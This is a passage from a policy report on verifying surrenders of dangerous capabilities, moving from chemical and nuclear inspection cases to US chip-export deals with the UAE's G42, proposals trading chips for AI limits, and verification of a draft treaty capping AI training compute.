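Payers tend to concentrate on q because inspection is a technical problem with technical solutions. Syria shows what happens when F is too small. The OPCW doubted the declaration from 2014 onwards and reported its doubts every month. In July 2020 its council gave Syria 90 days to put things right. Syria did nothing, and the following April the OPCW's members suspended some of its rights in the organisation. Detection had largely worked, but the penalty was trivial for a government fighting for its life. (American missile strikes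 in 2017 and 2018 punished the use of chemical weapons, which was a separate matter from the false declaration.)

Forfeiting money held in escrow, as suggested earlier for Iran's uranium, is a penalty that needs no coalition or United Nations vote. But the party surrendering its weapons or materials needs to know that the search will end, or it will assume it will never get the money. The contract could release the money in stages, for example after inspectors have visited an agreed number of sites and interviewed the people they asked to see.

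Inspectors also need to discover a hidden store before the holder makes it into a working weapon. After that, the holder may be able to deter any punishment, and F falls just when the payer needs it. Checks have to be weeks apart for bomb-grade uranium, while a yearly visit may be enough for natural uranium.

### Monitoring after the surrender

How much monitoring is needed after a surrender depends on what the holder keeps. A country that has shipped out its highly enriched uranium and never had an enrichment plant needs little more than ordinary safeguards, but one that has kept its centrifuges needs closer monitoring.

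Even harmless leftover material can need monitoring. Under the uranium deal as repaired in 1999, Russia took back natural uranium and promised to keep a stockpile of it. Americans visited the storage yard every year from 2001 to 2004, checked the serial numbers on the cylinders and found the declared quantities each time. Routine checks like these are easy to cut from a budget, so the payer should fund them at the start.

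The return of CFC-11 in China showed why later monitoring should also extend beyond the original list. For a weapons programme, this means keeping the right to inspect new sites and staying in touch with the scientists who know how to restart it.

### When inspection exposes the holder

More inspection can make a deal harder to reach, because even an honest holder may share Iran's fear that inspections will show its enemies where to bomb. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement needs enough transparency to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

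An example with invented numbers shows how the two conditions can conflict. Suppose the holder gains 50 units by cheating and loses 100 if inspectors catch it. To deter cheating, inspectors need slightly more than a 50% chance of catching it. If opening each tenth of the holder's military sites adds ten percentage points to that chance, the holder has to open just over half of them. Suppose the deal would be worth 20 units to the holder without inspections. If the holder loses 3 units from the added danger of attack for each tenth it opens, it loses about 15 in total and still gains from the deal. If it loses 5 units for each tenth, it loses about 25 in total and would do better to refuse. Reducing access enough to make the deal worthwhile would then leave inspectors with too small a chance of catching it to deter cheating.

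A larger penalty can make the deal workable. If the holder stands to lose 150, a detection chance of just over one in three is enough to deter cheating. The holder can then open about a third of its sites, at a loss of about 17. This is another reason not to rely on inspection alone.

Coe and Vaynman support the argument with evidence from Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Iraq had the clearest reason to fear inspections. American intelligence used the United Nations inspections to listen in on Iraqi security communications, and in December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed Iraq just after the inspectors left. Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had already destroyed most of its banned weapons, and outsiders understandably took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

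The argument probably explains less about cases like Kazakhstan, where the payer was friendly and the holder wanted the material gone. It also gives a dishonest holder a respectable excuse, because a government hiding weapons at a base can turn inspectors away by claiming, as an honest government might, that it is protecting its air defences. But the payer can test the excuse by offering inspection methods that reveal less about those defences.

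One such method is managed access, in which inspectors see what they need to check a specific claim and as little else as possible. The uranium purchase used it throughout. Monitors measured weapon parts without opening the containers, and Russian technicians operated the portable detectors while the Americans watched. When the Americans wanted to see the parts being cut up, the Energy Department suggested covering the parts with shrouds. One Russian plant was interested in a demonstration, but the atomic energy ministry hadn't approved it by 1999. An instrument can reveal even less by showing only a green or red light, so that inspectors learn whether an object contains weapons-grade uranium but nothing about its design.

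Each of these protections also creates a way to cheat. A shroud can hide a substitution, and a technician who works for the holder can mishandle a reading. Both sides therefore need to examine the equipment beforehand. Ideally, they choose at random from several identical sets, and one side uses one set while the other takes another apart.

Third-party inspectors are the other common remedy. The IAEA or the OPCW can confirm that a site is empty without giving the payer its floor plan. This works only if the holder trusts the agency to keep secrets, which is harder because agencies depend on member states for staff, money and intelligence. Iran's accusation that its enemies exploited the IAEA's authority shows that a holder can lose this trust, whether or not the accusation is fair. Inspectors from countries that the holder trusts may help, as long as the payer trusts them too.

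Managed access and outside inspectors protect secret designs better than secret locations, because inspectors have to know where a store is to visit it. A holder that fears an air strike may be better protected by shortening the time between disclosure and removal. If it reveals a store only when the aircraft and containers are ready, its enemies have days rather than months to strike before the store is emptied. Dilution on site leaves the holder more exposed, because the whole stock may have to stay in a known building until the work is done.

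## Exchanges over AI chips and models

No state or firm has publicly given up a dangerous AI capability in return for a benefit. But some buyers have accepted conditions in return for AI chips. The best-documented example is G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates.

### How G42 changed suppliers

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. The company had ties to Chinese firms such as Huawei, and American officials feared that advanced chips sold to the UAE could leak to China.

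In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and a board seat. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025) describes the terms. G42 would run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, and move key parts of its infrastructure there. The two companies also signed a binding Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Both governments contributed to the negotiations but, despite the agreement's name, were not parties to it. The companies promised to obey American export law, raise security standards and guard against the diversion of Microsoft's technology. Microsoft has said that G42 would also check its customers' identities to exclude Chinese entities.

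G42 went further than the agreement required. It removed Huawei equipment, sold its stakes in various Chinese technology companies, and promised to screen business partners against a US government list. It took some of these steps in anticipation of the agreement and others in response to it. In September 2024 the United States approved exports of advanced chips to a facility that Microsoft operates in the UAE, with limits on who could use them and how.

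G42 gave up a supplier relationship and some investments, but no dangerous AI capability, and gained access to better chips. The United States reduced the risk that China would use American chips through the UAE. The case is weak evidence of whether a holder would surrender an AI capability it valued, but it shows how the side offering chips can attach conditions to them and how well those conditions last.

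Microsoft and G42 mostly enforce the agreement themselves, though American officials oversee the export licences. A joint committee is supposed to review compliance every quarter. Disputes can go to arbitration in London rather than to the UAE's courts, and a breach can bring financial penalties. Microsoft is well placed to notice problems because it runs the cloud systems inside G42's data centres. But it is also G42's shareholder and supplier, so reporting a serious breach could cost it money. The agreement is unpublished, so outsiders can't check whether either company is complying. According to Chavez, it appears to cover only the systems that Microsoft operates, leaving out G42's projects with other suppliers.

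### From one facility to licence-free chips

American approvals have since grown much larger, and the known conditions have loosened. The table draws on Chavez; Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), a Chinese academic analysis; and the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), which contains the current rule.

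| Date | What the United States approved or planned | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Chips for one Microsoft-operated facility | Limits on access and use, including some aimed at China |
| May 2025 | A preliminary plan for up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, about 100,000 of them for G42 | Expected to include a ban on Chinese technology and staff, usage logs and American inspections |
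| November 2025 | The equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for G42 and Humain, a Saudi company | Security and compliance terms, not published in full |
| July 2026 | Chips without a licence for G42, its cloud division Core42, the UAE government and listed American companies | G42 and Core42 have to become American companies or seek renewal by 6 April 2027 |

The May 2025 plan came with Stargate UAE, a ten-square-mile data centre campus that G42 would fund and build, and where American companies such as OpenAI would run the AI systems. When Chavez wrote in October 2025, the campus had no equivalent of the Microsoft agreement, and negotiators hadn't settled the security terms. The July 2026 rule makes some of those terms harder to impose, because a shipment that needs no licence can't carry licence conditions. Inspection rights now need another basis, such as a contract with the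 seller. General American restrictions on dangerous users and uses still apply, and other Emirati companies still need a licence unless they win approval.

The reasons for the benefit also changed. The Commerce Department credited the UAE with effective export controls, but it cited Emirati help in the war against Iran and more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States as well. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that the UAE had carried out dozens of airstrikes and that its officials lobbied the White House for the change after the war began. According to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*, no other Middle Eastern state, including Israel, has the same status.

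Critics question the deal's security and the motives behind it. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said that being a good partner against Iran didn't show that the UAE could keep a data centre secure. Others object to building so much computing power outside the United States. Democrats in Congress point out that Tahnoon and others agreed to buy 49 percent of a Trump family cryptocurrency company for $500 million, four days before President Trump's second inauguration. The White House denies any conflict of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, said he hadn't discussed the chips with Trump's family or the company.

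Even if the decision was entirely proper, the exchange is hard to enforce because there were so many motives for it. If the United States supplies chips only as a reward for cutting ties with China, a new deal with Huawei is a clear reason to stop shipments. But if it is also rewarding airstrikes and investment, it may overlook a breach to protect the rest of the relationship, and G42 can't be sure which conduct will earn a renewal.

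It is also unclear how G42 would meet the requirement to become an American company. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), from early November, reports that export lawyers had never seen such a clause and didn't know whether registering in an American state would satisfy it, or whether G42 would have to sell a majority stake. Emirati officials had indicated that they planned majority American ownership, but in its statement to EnterpriseAM, G42 committed only to complying with the rules. G42 promises its customers "sovereign AI", meaning computing power that stays under their own legal and political control. American ownership would weaken that promise, because American courts can order American companies to hand over data held abroad.

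The expiry date gives the United States another chance to negotiate. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* confirms that the two companies lose their status automatically unless the department acts. But they would keep the chips they already received, and G42 can buy freely until April. The UAE also has leverage as a large investor in American AI companies.

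Saudi Arabia's deals are at an earlier stage. Humain planned to start with 18,000 Nvidia chips, and Amazon's cloud business agreed to invest with it in a separate project worth more than $5 billion. Chavez found no published security agreement for either. Humain now aims for 3 gigawatts of data centres by 2030, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain*. However, Saudi buyers still need American licences that G42 does not need.

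### Rules that offer chips for conditions

The United States has also tried to replace individual deals with general rules. One surviving example is the validated end-user programme for data centres, which began in 2024. Operators volunteer for strict security and compliance checks, and in return they can receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The programme suits companies that expect to buy repeatedly, but none of the four Gulf projects that Chavez studied had publicly obtained this status.

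The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, published in January 2025, was more ambitious. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the rule let close allies buy chips freely and kept the existing ban on arms-embargoed countries such as China. Most other countries could each import up to 50,000 H100-equivalents from 2025 to 2027. A country could double that limit by signing an agreement with the United States, which made the reward for cooperating unusually clear.

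The rule's exemption for small orders let each company buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, so ten shell companies could have bought 17,000 between them. The Carnegie analysis proposed cutting the exemption to about 300 and letting countries earn a place in the favoured group. Instead, the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, that it was rescinding it.

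The US Commerce Department still enforces its older licence requirements for China, Russia and other countries of concern, including parts of the Middle East and Central Asia. Guidance from May 2026 confirmed that these requirements also cover companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries, wherever those companies operate (Wise, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*). Buyers in most other countries can get advanced chips without promising anything in return. A future American government that wanted to trade chips for restraint would first have to take that access away, which would seriously strain diplomatic relations.

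In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that US officials were drafting a rule that would have set conditions on AI chip exports according to the size of the order. Orders of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have faced light checks, and larger ones would have needed advance approval. For orders of more than 200,000, the buyer's government would have had to give security assurances and the buyer to make a "matching investment" in American AI. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, thought the rule could help stop the technology from spreading but feared that its worldwide scope was meant for bargaining with allies. A White House official said the draft didn't reflect Trump's policy, and the government withdrew it on 13 March.

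Three days later the Commerce Department opened a new phase of the American AI Exports Program. From 1 April, groups of American companies had 90 days to propose complete packages of chips, data storage, models, security and applications. The program is mainly a way to sell American technology. It may draw buyers away from Chinese suppliers, much as the Microsoft deal did with G42, but it doesn't require them to give up any AI capability.

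No public agreement in 2026 has traded Chinese or American restraint in AI for access to technology. The nearest thing to a chip exchange with China is a one-sided change in US export policy. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the licensing rules for certain exports. Fudan University reports that officials could then consider sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, subject to a cap on volume, outside testing and a ban on military use. China's government promised no limits on its own AI development in return. Maxwell Roberts of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy objected that the United States would struggle to verify how Chinese buyers used the chips.

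### Three proposals

Researchers have proposed offering chips as a reward for accepting limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. No government has adopted any of these proposals.

| Proposal | What participants give up | What they receive | How compliance is enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | The freedom to develop frontier AI without common safety rules, or to help outsiders do so | Chips, access to models, technical help or cash | Inspections, reviews by other members and expulsion |
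| Secure Chips Agreement | The freedom to leave frontier AI unregulated | The right to import advanced chips | An international agency certifies each state's rules; others refuse to sell chips to uncertified states |
| Conditional benefit sharing | The freedom to ignore shared safety standards | A share of AI's economic and social benefits | Loss of access to the benefits |

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies use their control of the AI chip supply chain to form a club. These countries contribute over 90 percent of the chain's value, and one Taiwanese company makes about 90 percent of advanced AI chips. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and keep outsiders from undercutting them. The shared benefits would compensate poorer members for the burden of the rules.

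In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) divides similar tasks between two institutions. An International AI Agency would set safeguards and monitor them, and only states that met its standards could import the best chips. Belfield argues that chips are in one way easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each of the nuclear-related goods on the main export control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

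Belfield also proposes a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together. For the companies, this would be much closer to a real surrender, because they would eventually merge their own frontier projects into the shared one.

The third group of proposals begins with the worry that a few countries will keep most of the gains from AI. Dennis, Manning and colleagues examine ways to spread them in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025). Many supporters want this for the sake of development or fairness, without asking recipients to give up anything in return. The report, published by the research centre GovAI, also lists strategic reasons, including making access conditional on common safety rules. *Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that the United States could offer money or monitored access to private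 models to win agreements it wants.

All three kinds of proposal need a baseline, which is harder to set for AI than for uranium. Many treaty proposals use training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found suggested thresholds for closer regulation between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold range. Even the highest is below the training compute of GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023, which Belfield puts at about 2 × 10²⁵. A state that agrees to a low threshold could be accepting oversight of ordinary commercial work. The threshold would also need regular revision, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with fewer calculations.

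### Why states without frontier AI might accept

Most states would give up very little under these proposals. Belfield estimates that a leading training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts of power, tens of millions of H100-equivalents and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. A state that could never afford such a run loses almost nothing by promising not to attempt one without supervision, so V in the acceptance test is low. B could be high. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* that billions of people may otherwise miss out on AI's benefits.

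However, B should include only what the state gains compared with refusing. Suppose American chips and models are worth 100 to a state, following the safety rules is a burden of 30, and the state is 80 percent sure that the United States will keep supplying it. With no other supplier, it expects a benefit of 80 and accepts. If it could get 60 from Chinese suppliers anyway, the American offer adds only 40, and the expected gain is 32, just above the burden. If the Chinese alternative improves to 70, the expected gain falls to 24 and the state refuses.

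This approach depends on how good the alternatives are. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, an advocacy paper, says that China's chip output is severely constrained and its chips are at least a generation behind. Chavez sees China advancing rapidly and warns that the opportunity for American partnerships may be closing. Both could be right, because a buyer with modest needs may accept older chips if China can make enough of them. O'Keefe concedes that a successful Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken Chips for Peace unless China joined.

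Open-weight models, which anyone can download, weaken the offer of model access more than the offer of chips. A state that can download a good model has less reason to accept conditions for access to an American one. But it still needs chips to run the model for many users, so open models could make chips more valuable. O'Keefe would extend export controls to the weights of high-risk models. That could prevent some future releases, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

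The supplier also has to avoid providing the means to break the deal. A state could collect chips for several years and then leave. O'Keefe recognises this danger and says benefits have to be robust to defection. Expulsion would stop new deliveries, but the old chips would still work. If the computing power needed for a frontier run doubled every year, a state expelled with half the required amount would have only an eighth of it two years later, and would fall behind the leaders. But training methods improve, so the same chips could still produce more capable models each year, and expulsion wouldn't keep the state below a fixed level of danger.

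Remote access to models, or to computing power in someone else's data centre, is safer for the provider because it can end the service at once. That also makes it less attractive to a state that wants independence. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* names technological self-determination as one of the main reasons for sharing benefits, and G42's customers want "sovereign AI" for a similar reason. The American think tank CNAS (2025) recommends helping the Gulf states build data centres, but with safeguards to keep those states from overtaking the United States. A recipient that knows about this limit may reasonably doubt that the offer will stay generous.

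A reasonable compromise would give each member enough chips of its own for public services and local companies, and provide remote access to any computing power beyond that. A member that left would keep a useful amount of computing power, but not enough to train a frontier model. The limit on members' own chips would have to fall as training became more efficient, and members might see each reduction as the provider taking back part of its promise.

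### Why the leaders have less reason to accept

The United States and its leading companies already have the best chips, so offering them chips adds little. Their V is also very high, because they expect enormous profits or a military advantage from staying ahead. O'Keefe acknowledges that governments may be lenient with their national champions and may find it hardest to regulate AI they develop themselves.

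China is a more plausible recipient, because it wants better chips than it can make in quantity. But it has good reason to fear that the United States would later cut off the supply, which lowers p and makes China's own chip industry more valuable. The United States has doubts too, because chips that persuade China to accept limits would also strengthen it if it broke those limits.

The advocates' main reply is that the leaders need restraint from one another more than they need chips. O'Keefe argues that all states lose from a race to the bottom if it ends in a global catastrophe. On this view, each leader slows down somewhat in return for its rival doing the same, which is closer to mutual arms reduction than to a purchase. Such a deal can work only if both take the danger seriously and can check each other's conduct.

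GovAI adds that sharing benefits could make the race less intense by making it less bad to lose. Suppose two rivals are evenly matched, and the winner gets 100 while the loser gets nothing. Cutting corners on safety raises a rival's chance of winning by ten percentage points, which is worth 10, but adds an accident risk equivalent to losing 7, so both cut corners. If the winner had to give the loser 35, winning would be worth only 30 more than losing. The higher chance of winning would then be worth just 3, less than the 7 lost to accident risk, and both would do better to be careful.

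The weak point is again the payer's promise, because the winner would owe the money when it had least to fear from the loser. In this example, each rival will still cut corners unless it believes there is at least a 43 percent chance that the winner will pay. The rivals could raise that chance by exchanging shares in each other's AI companies before the race is decided, though a government that won a decisive advantage could still confiscate the shares.

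Firms are easier to restrain than states because their own governments can regulate them. Belfield suggests that a government could stop a company from acquiring a large stock of advanced chips unless it submitted to oversight. This is a condition on doing business rather than a voluntary exchange, but the company does benefit if its competitors face the same rule. According to Belfield, regulators would have to deal with only five to ten of the largest companies. That advantage depends on frontier training staying expensive. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many smaller sites, let more developers reach the frontier.

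## Verifying a surrender of AI computing power

If a government or company agreed to limit its AI work in return for a benefit, the party providing the benefit would need a way to check compliance. How well it could check depends on what the government or company gives up.

| Given up | What inspectors could confirm | What would stay in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Their number, type and serial numbers, and their destruction | Whether the holder has more elsewhere |
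| Data centres | Their location, size and power use, and whether they are switched off | What the chips compute when they are on |
| Model weights | That a declared copy performs as claimed, and that the holder deleted it | Whether other copies exist |
| Research knowledge | That a project closed and its staff moved to other work | Whether anyone is continuing it in secret |

Chips are the closest thing in AI to a stock of uranium, so proposals tend to start with them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, considers tracking other resources instead. But electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up so little space that inspectors would have to intrude much further to find them.

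Controlling chips also limits what a holder can do with a model copy, or an idea for a better model, that it has secretly kept, because it needs chips to use either. The protection is weaker for a finished model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

### The chip-consolidation clause

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a full agreement centred on chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt could last decades. They accept that governments don't yet have the political will to sign the agreement.

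The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no permission. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were already over the limit, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. Anyone can download the weights of many of these models, so the draft doesn't try to recall them, but it bans further training of them beyond 10²³ calculations.

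Nobody could enforce these limits without knowing where the chips are. Article V therefore requires each country to bring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared, monitored facilities. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so very few individuals own that many. Chips in different places still count as one cluster if fast links connect them or they work on the same job.

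The main duties are:

- Within 120 days, each country finds its clusters, consolidates them and gives an international technical body a register of their locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers.
- It updates the register at least every 90 days.
- It gives 14 days' notice before moving chips, and waits for the body's approval.
- It treats broken chips as working ones until the body certifies their destruction.

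The last duty stops an owner from writing off chips as broken and then using them in secret.

Owners keep their chips. A large data centre stays in place and in private hands, but its owner accepts monitoring. The owner of a small cluster may have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely, much as cloud customers already use other people's machines.

The owner gives up privacy and some uses of the chips, but the chips still work, so the surrender is easy to reverse. A country that expelled the inspectors while it had 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁴ calculations in about three hours, and one a hundred times larger in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and closing the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the milder version because it keeps current AI services running. They also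 expect other countries could quickly disable chips gathered in known places.

### What the owners get in return

The draft offers owners very little. They can keep running existing models and doing other permitted work, which they could already do. The benefits go mainly to member states, which may buy and make AI chips under supervision, while sales to non-members face a presumption of denial.

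Owners can't refuse, so for them the clause is regulation rather than a voluntary exchange. A state that stays out could face sanctions or action to disrupt its AI projects. Scher and colleagues argue that voluntary registration wouldn't be enough, because some owners would refuse and the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips. They mention compensation only as a constitutional requirement if the U.S. government took private property.

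Payment could still help with small clusters, which are the hardest to find. A 100-chip cluster would cost about $3 million to buy outright, at about $31,000 a chip, and should cost much less to move and host. Paying the owners of giant data centres to declare them would be worse value, since intelligence agencies probably already know where those are. The usual baseline rules would apply to these payments.

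### The threshold arithmetic

The cluster limit and the training limits are meant to work together. An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second with 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that speeds up AI work. At half that speed, which is optimistic but realistic for training, 16 of them do

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second

They would reach 10²² calculations in about 633,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. Reaching 10²⁴ would take a hundred times as long, or two years. With 16-bit numbers, both times would double. An unmonitored owner could therefore reach the monitoring threshold within weeks, but would need at least two years to reach the banned level.

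The next table extends the same arithmetic to larger clusters and adds the draft's assessment of how easy they are to find.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²⁴ calculations | How easy it is to find |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | Challenging |
| 100 | 4 months | Quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |

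Mid-sized clusters are the problem for verification. Someone with a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could break the ban in under two weeks, and nobody knows how reliably inspectors would find one. Countries can look for these clusters by checking sales records, requiring reports, and interviewing technicians who build data centres, but this depends on each government searching honestly in its own country.

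Scher and colleagues discuss starting with the largest sites, for example by giving those with more than 100,000 H100s ten days to comply and those with more than 10,000 another thirty days. This would match the order in which intelligence services could find the sites, but it would also give the owners of smaller clusters more time to hide them.

### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

The draft limits calculations as a stand-in for limiting what a model can do, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it and inspectors can measure calculations. The limit restricts ability less as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the number of calculations needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year.

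At that rate, in about 4.2 years a permitted run of 10²² calculations would produce a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ calculations today, since 3 to the power of 4.2 is about 100. Someone with 16 H100s could then do in a week what takes two years now. The true rate is uncertain, so the table also shows a slower rate and two faster ones.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Years until 10²² calculations do the work of today's 10²⁴ | What 10²⁴ calculations would be worth after five years, in today's terms |
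|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.6 | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 times | 4.2 | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| 5 times | 2.9 | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 10²⁹ |

The draft lets the technical body lower the limits as algorithms improve, but repeated cuts soon become impractical. If the cluster limit fell threefold each year, it would drop from 16 H100s to about 5 after one year, about 2 after two, and less than one after three. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

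Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the calculations needed by a factor of about 7.2 on its own. Another improvement of that size would shorten the two-year run on 16 H100s to about 100 days, and inspectors might not yet know about it.

An estimate based on a single yearly rate may still be wrong about what a small hidden cluster could do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a later paper by the draft's lead author, cites evidence that several of the most important improvements have different effects in small and large training runs.

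### Six layers of verification

Inspectors must do more than find the chips, because the draft lets most of them keep running. Baker and colleagues divide the remaining work into four checks: that the holder did the computing work it declared, that this work followed the rules, that the declared data centres did no other large jobs, and that there are no large hidden clusters. A cheater will exploit the weakest check, so strengthening the other three does little good.

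They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four checks.

| Layer | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which code and data produced a model or an answer | Current chips probably aren't secure enough |
| Devices that record traffic between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
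| Sensors for power, heat and similar signals, with re-runs of sample work | Whether the declared work is real and accounts for all the computing | Estimates are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Almost any violation that staff know about | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and projects, even without the holder's help | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

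The third layer works somewhat like the bookkeeping at an enrichment plant. Sensors estimate how much computing a site did, and the holder declares the jobs that account for it. Inspectors then rerun randomly chosen pieces of those jobs on chips they trust and check whether the results roughly match. If the declared jobs are real but the site used much more power than those jobs needed, the holder did some computing that it didn't declare.

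As with Russian uranium, small errors matter when the total is large. If the sensors' estimate for a site with 100,000 H100s could be 5 percent too low, the holder could hide the work of 5,000 chips, which would reach 10²⁴ calculations in less than two and a half days. This layer might be precise enough to enforce a ban on the very largest runs, but it is far too imprecise to enforce the draft's limit at a site of this size.

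Baker and colleagues designed their framework for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, whereas the draft covers even clusters of just over 16 chips. They think the first two verification layers might be able to verify some small-scale uses. But their finding that states could eventually have six largely independent layers doesn't apply to everything the draft would ban.

Inspections could also expose the model weights that a company most wants to protect. One solution is a small computer cluster that both sides guard. The inspectors supply the machines and make sure they run the right tests, while the company controls the room and everything that leaves it. The company's model can go in, but only a short result comes out, such as "complies" or "doesn't comply". This is another form of managed access, and both sides need to vet the equipment, as they did with the instruments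 on the Russian pipes.

The three layers that rely on people need much less new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting staff at its partner Microsoft, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 94 percent. For a team of 30, the chance would be 26 percent. A state could reduce it further by carefully selecting and watching its team, and if AI systems did more of the engineering, there would be fewer people to report a violation.

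### Hardware guarantees and how ready they are

The most ambitious layer builds verification into the chips. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which can sign a record of the code and data each job used. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets an inspector test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions to the model's holder. Nvidia and other chip designers already offer versions of it. The UK's AI Security Institute has used some of them in a trial of confidential safety tests with the AI developer Anthropic.

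Commercial users mostly want these features to protect them from hackers, but under a treaty the features would have to withstand a government that owns the chips and can take them apart. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. Designers usually can't repair hardware flaws after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, so attaching devices to existing chips looks attractive. One family of designs, Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, received $4.1 million in research grants in 2024.

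A chip could go further and stop working properly unless it regularly receives permission. The payer could then disable chips it had already delivered, even if the recipient left the agreement. But it could also disable them in an unrelated dispute, shutting down any hospitals and banks that depended on them. A recipient would probably insist that several countries approve any shutdown, or demand much more in return.

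None of this was ready for use between rivals in 2026. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that chip features able to resist a state cheating in secret were still two to five years away, or late 2027 at the earliest. They relied on a 2024 estimate and had seen no significant progress since. Adding devices to chips that inspectors already track might take one to two years. In June 2026 Scher still listed methods for checking how chips are used as needing significant research.

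Cruder methods could work until better technology arrives. Inspectors can stay at a site around the clock, or confirm that the chips are off. The draft requires a shutdown wherever the technical body can't verify what the chips are doing. Another option is to connect chips only through slow cables. Training needs much faster links between chips than running a finished model does, at least with the algorithms of 2025, so the owner could keep serving customers but couldn't easily train a large model. All of these methods cost the owner something, and a payer that wants them should expect to pay for the lost use.

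### Whether anyone can verify a limit on research

Because better algorithms would undermine the limits on chips, the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover work on making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on training it outside monitored sites, and on better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

This part of the draft is the most like asking a holder to give up knowledge. Inspectors would have to show that researchers had stopped adding to what they know. Scher lists 28 measures that might help, although five, such as teaching researchers the rules, aren't verification in the usual sense.

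Small experiments are the main difficulty. An analysis that Scher cites found that developers had produced about half of the algorithmic improvements used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than 8 H100s. That is half the size at which the draft starts monitoring clusters. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

But an idea that works in a small experiment often fails in a large one, and a secret group would eventually want many more chips to test and use its discoveries. Inspectors would then have a second chance to detect them by reviewing the code for every sizeable training run at monitored sites and looking for methods that nobody had published or declared. The draft would also restrict runs above 10²² calculations to techniques on an approved list. This wouldn't prevent a secret discovery, but it would keep the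 group from using it on the largest machines unless the group also had a large hidden data centre.

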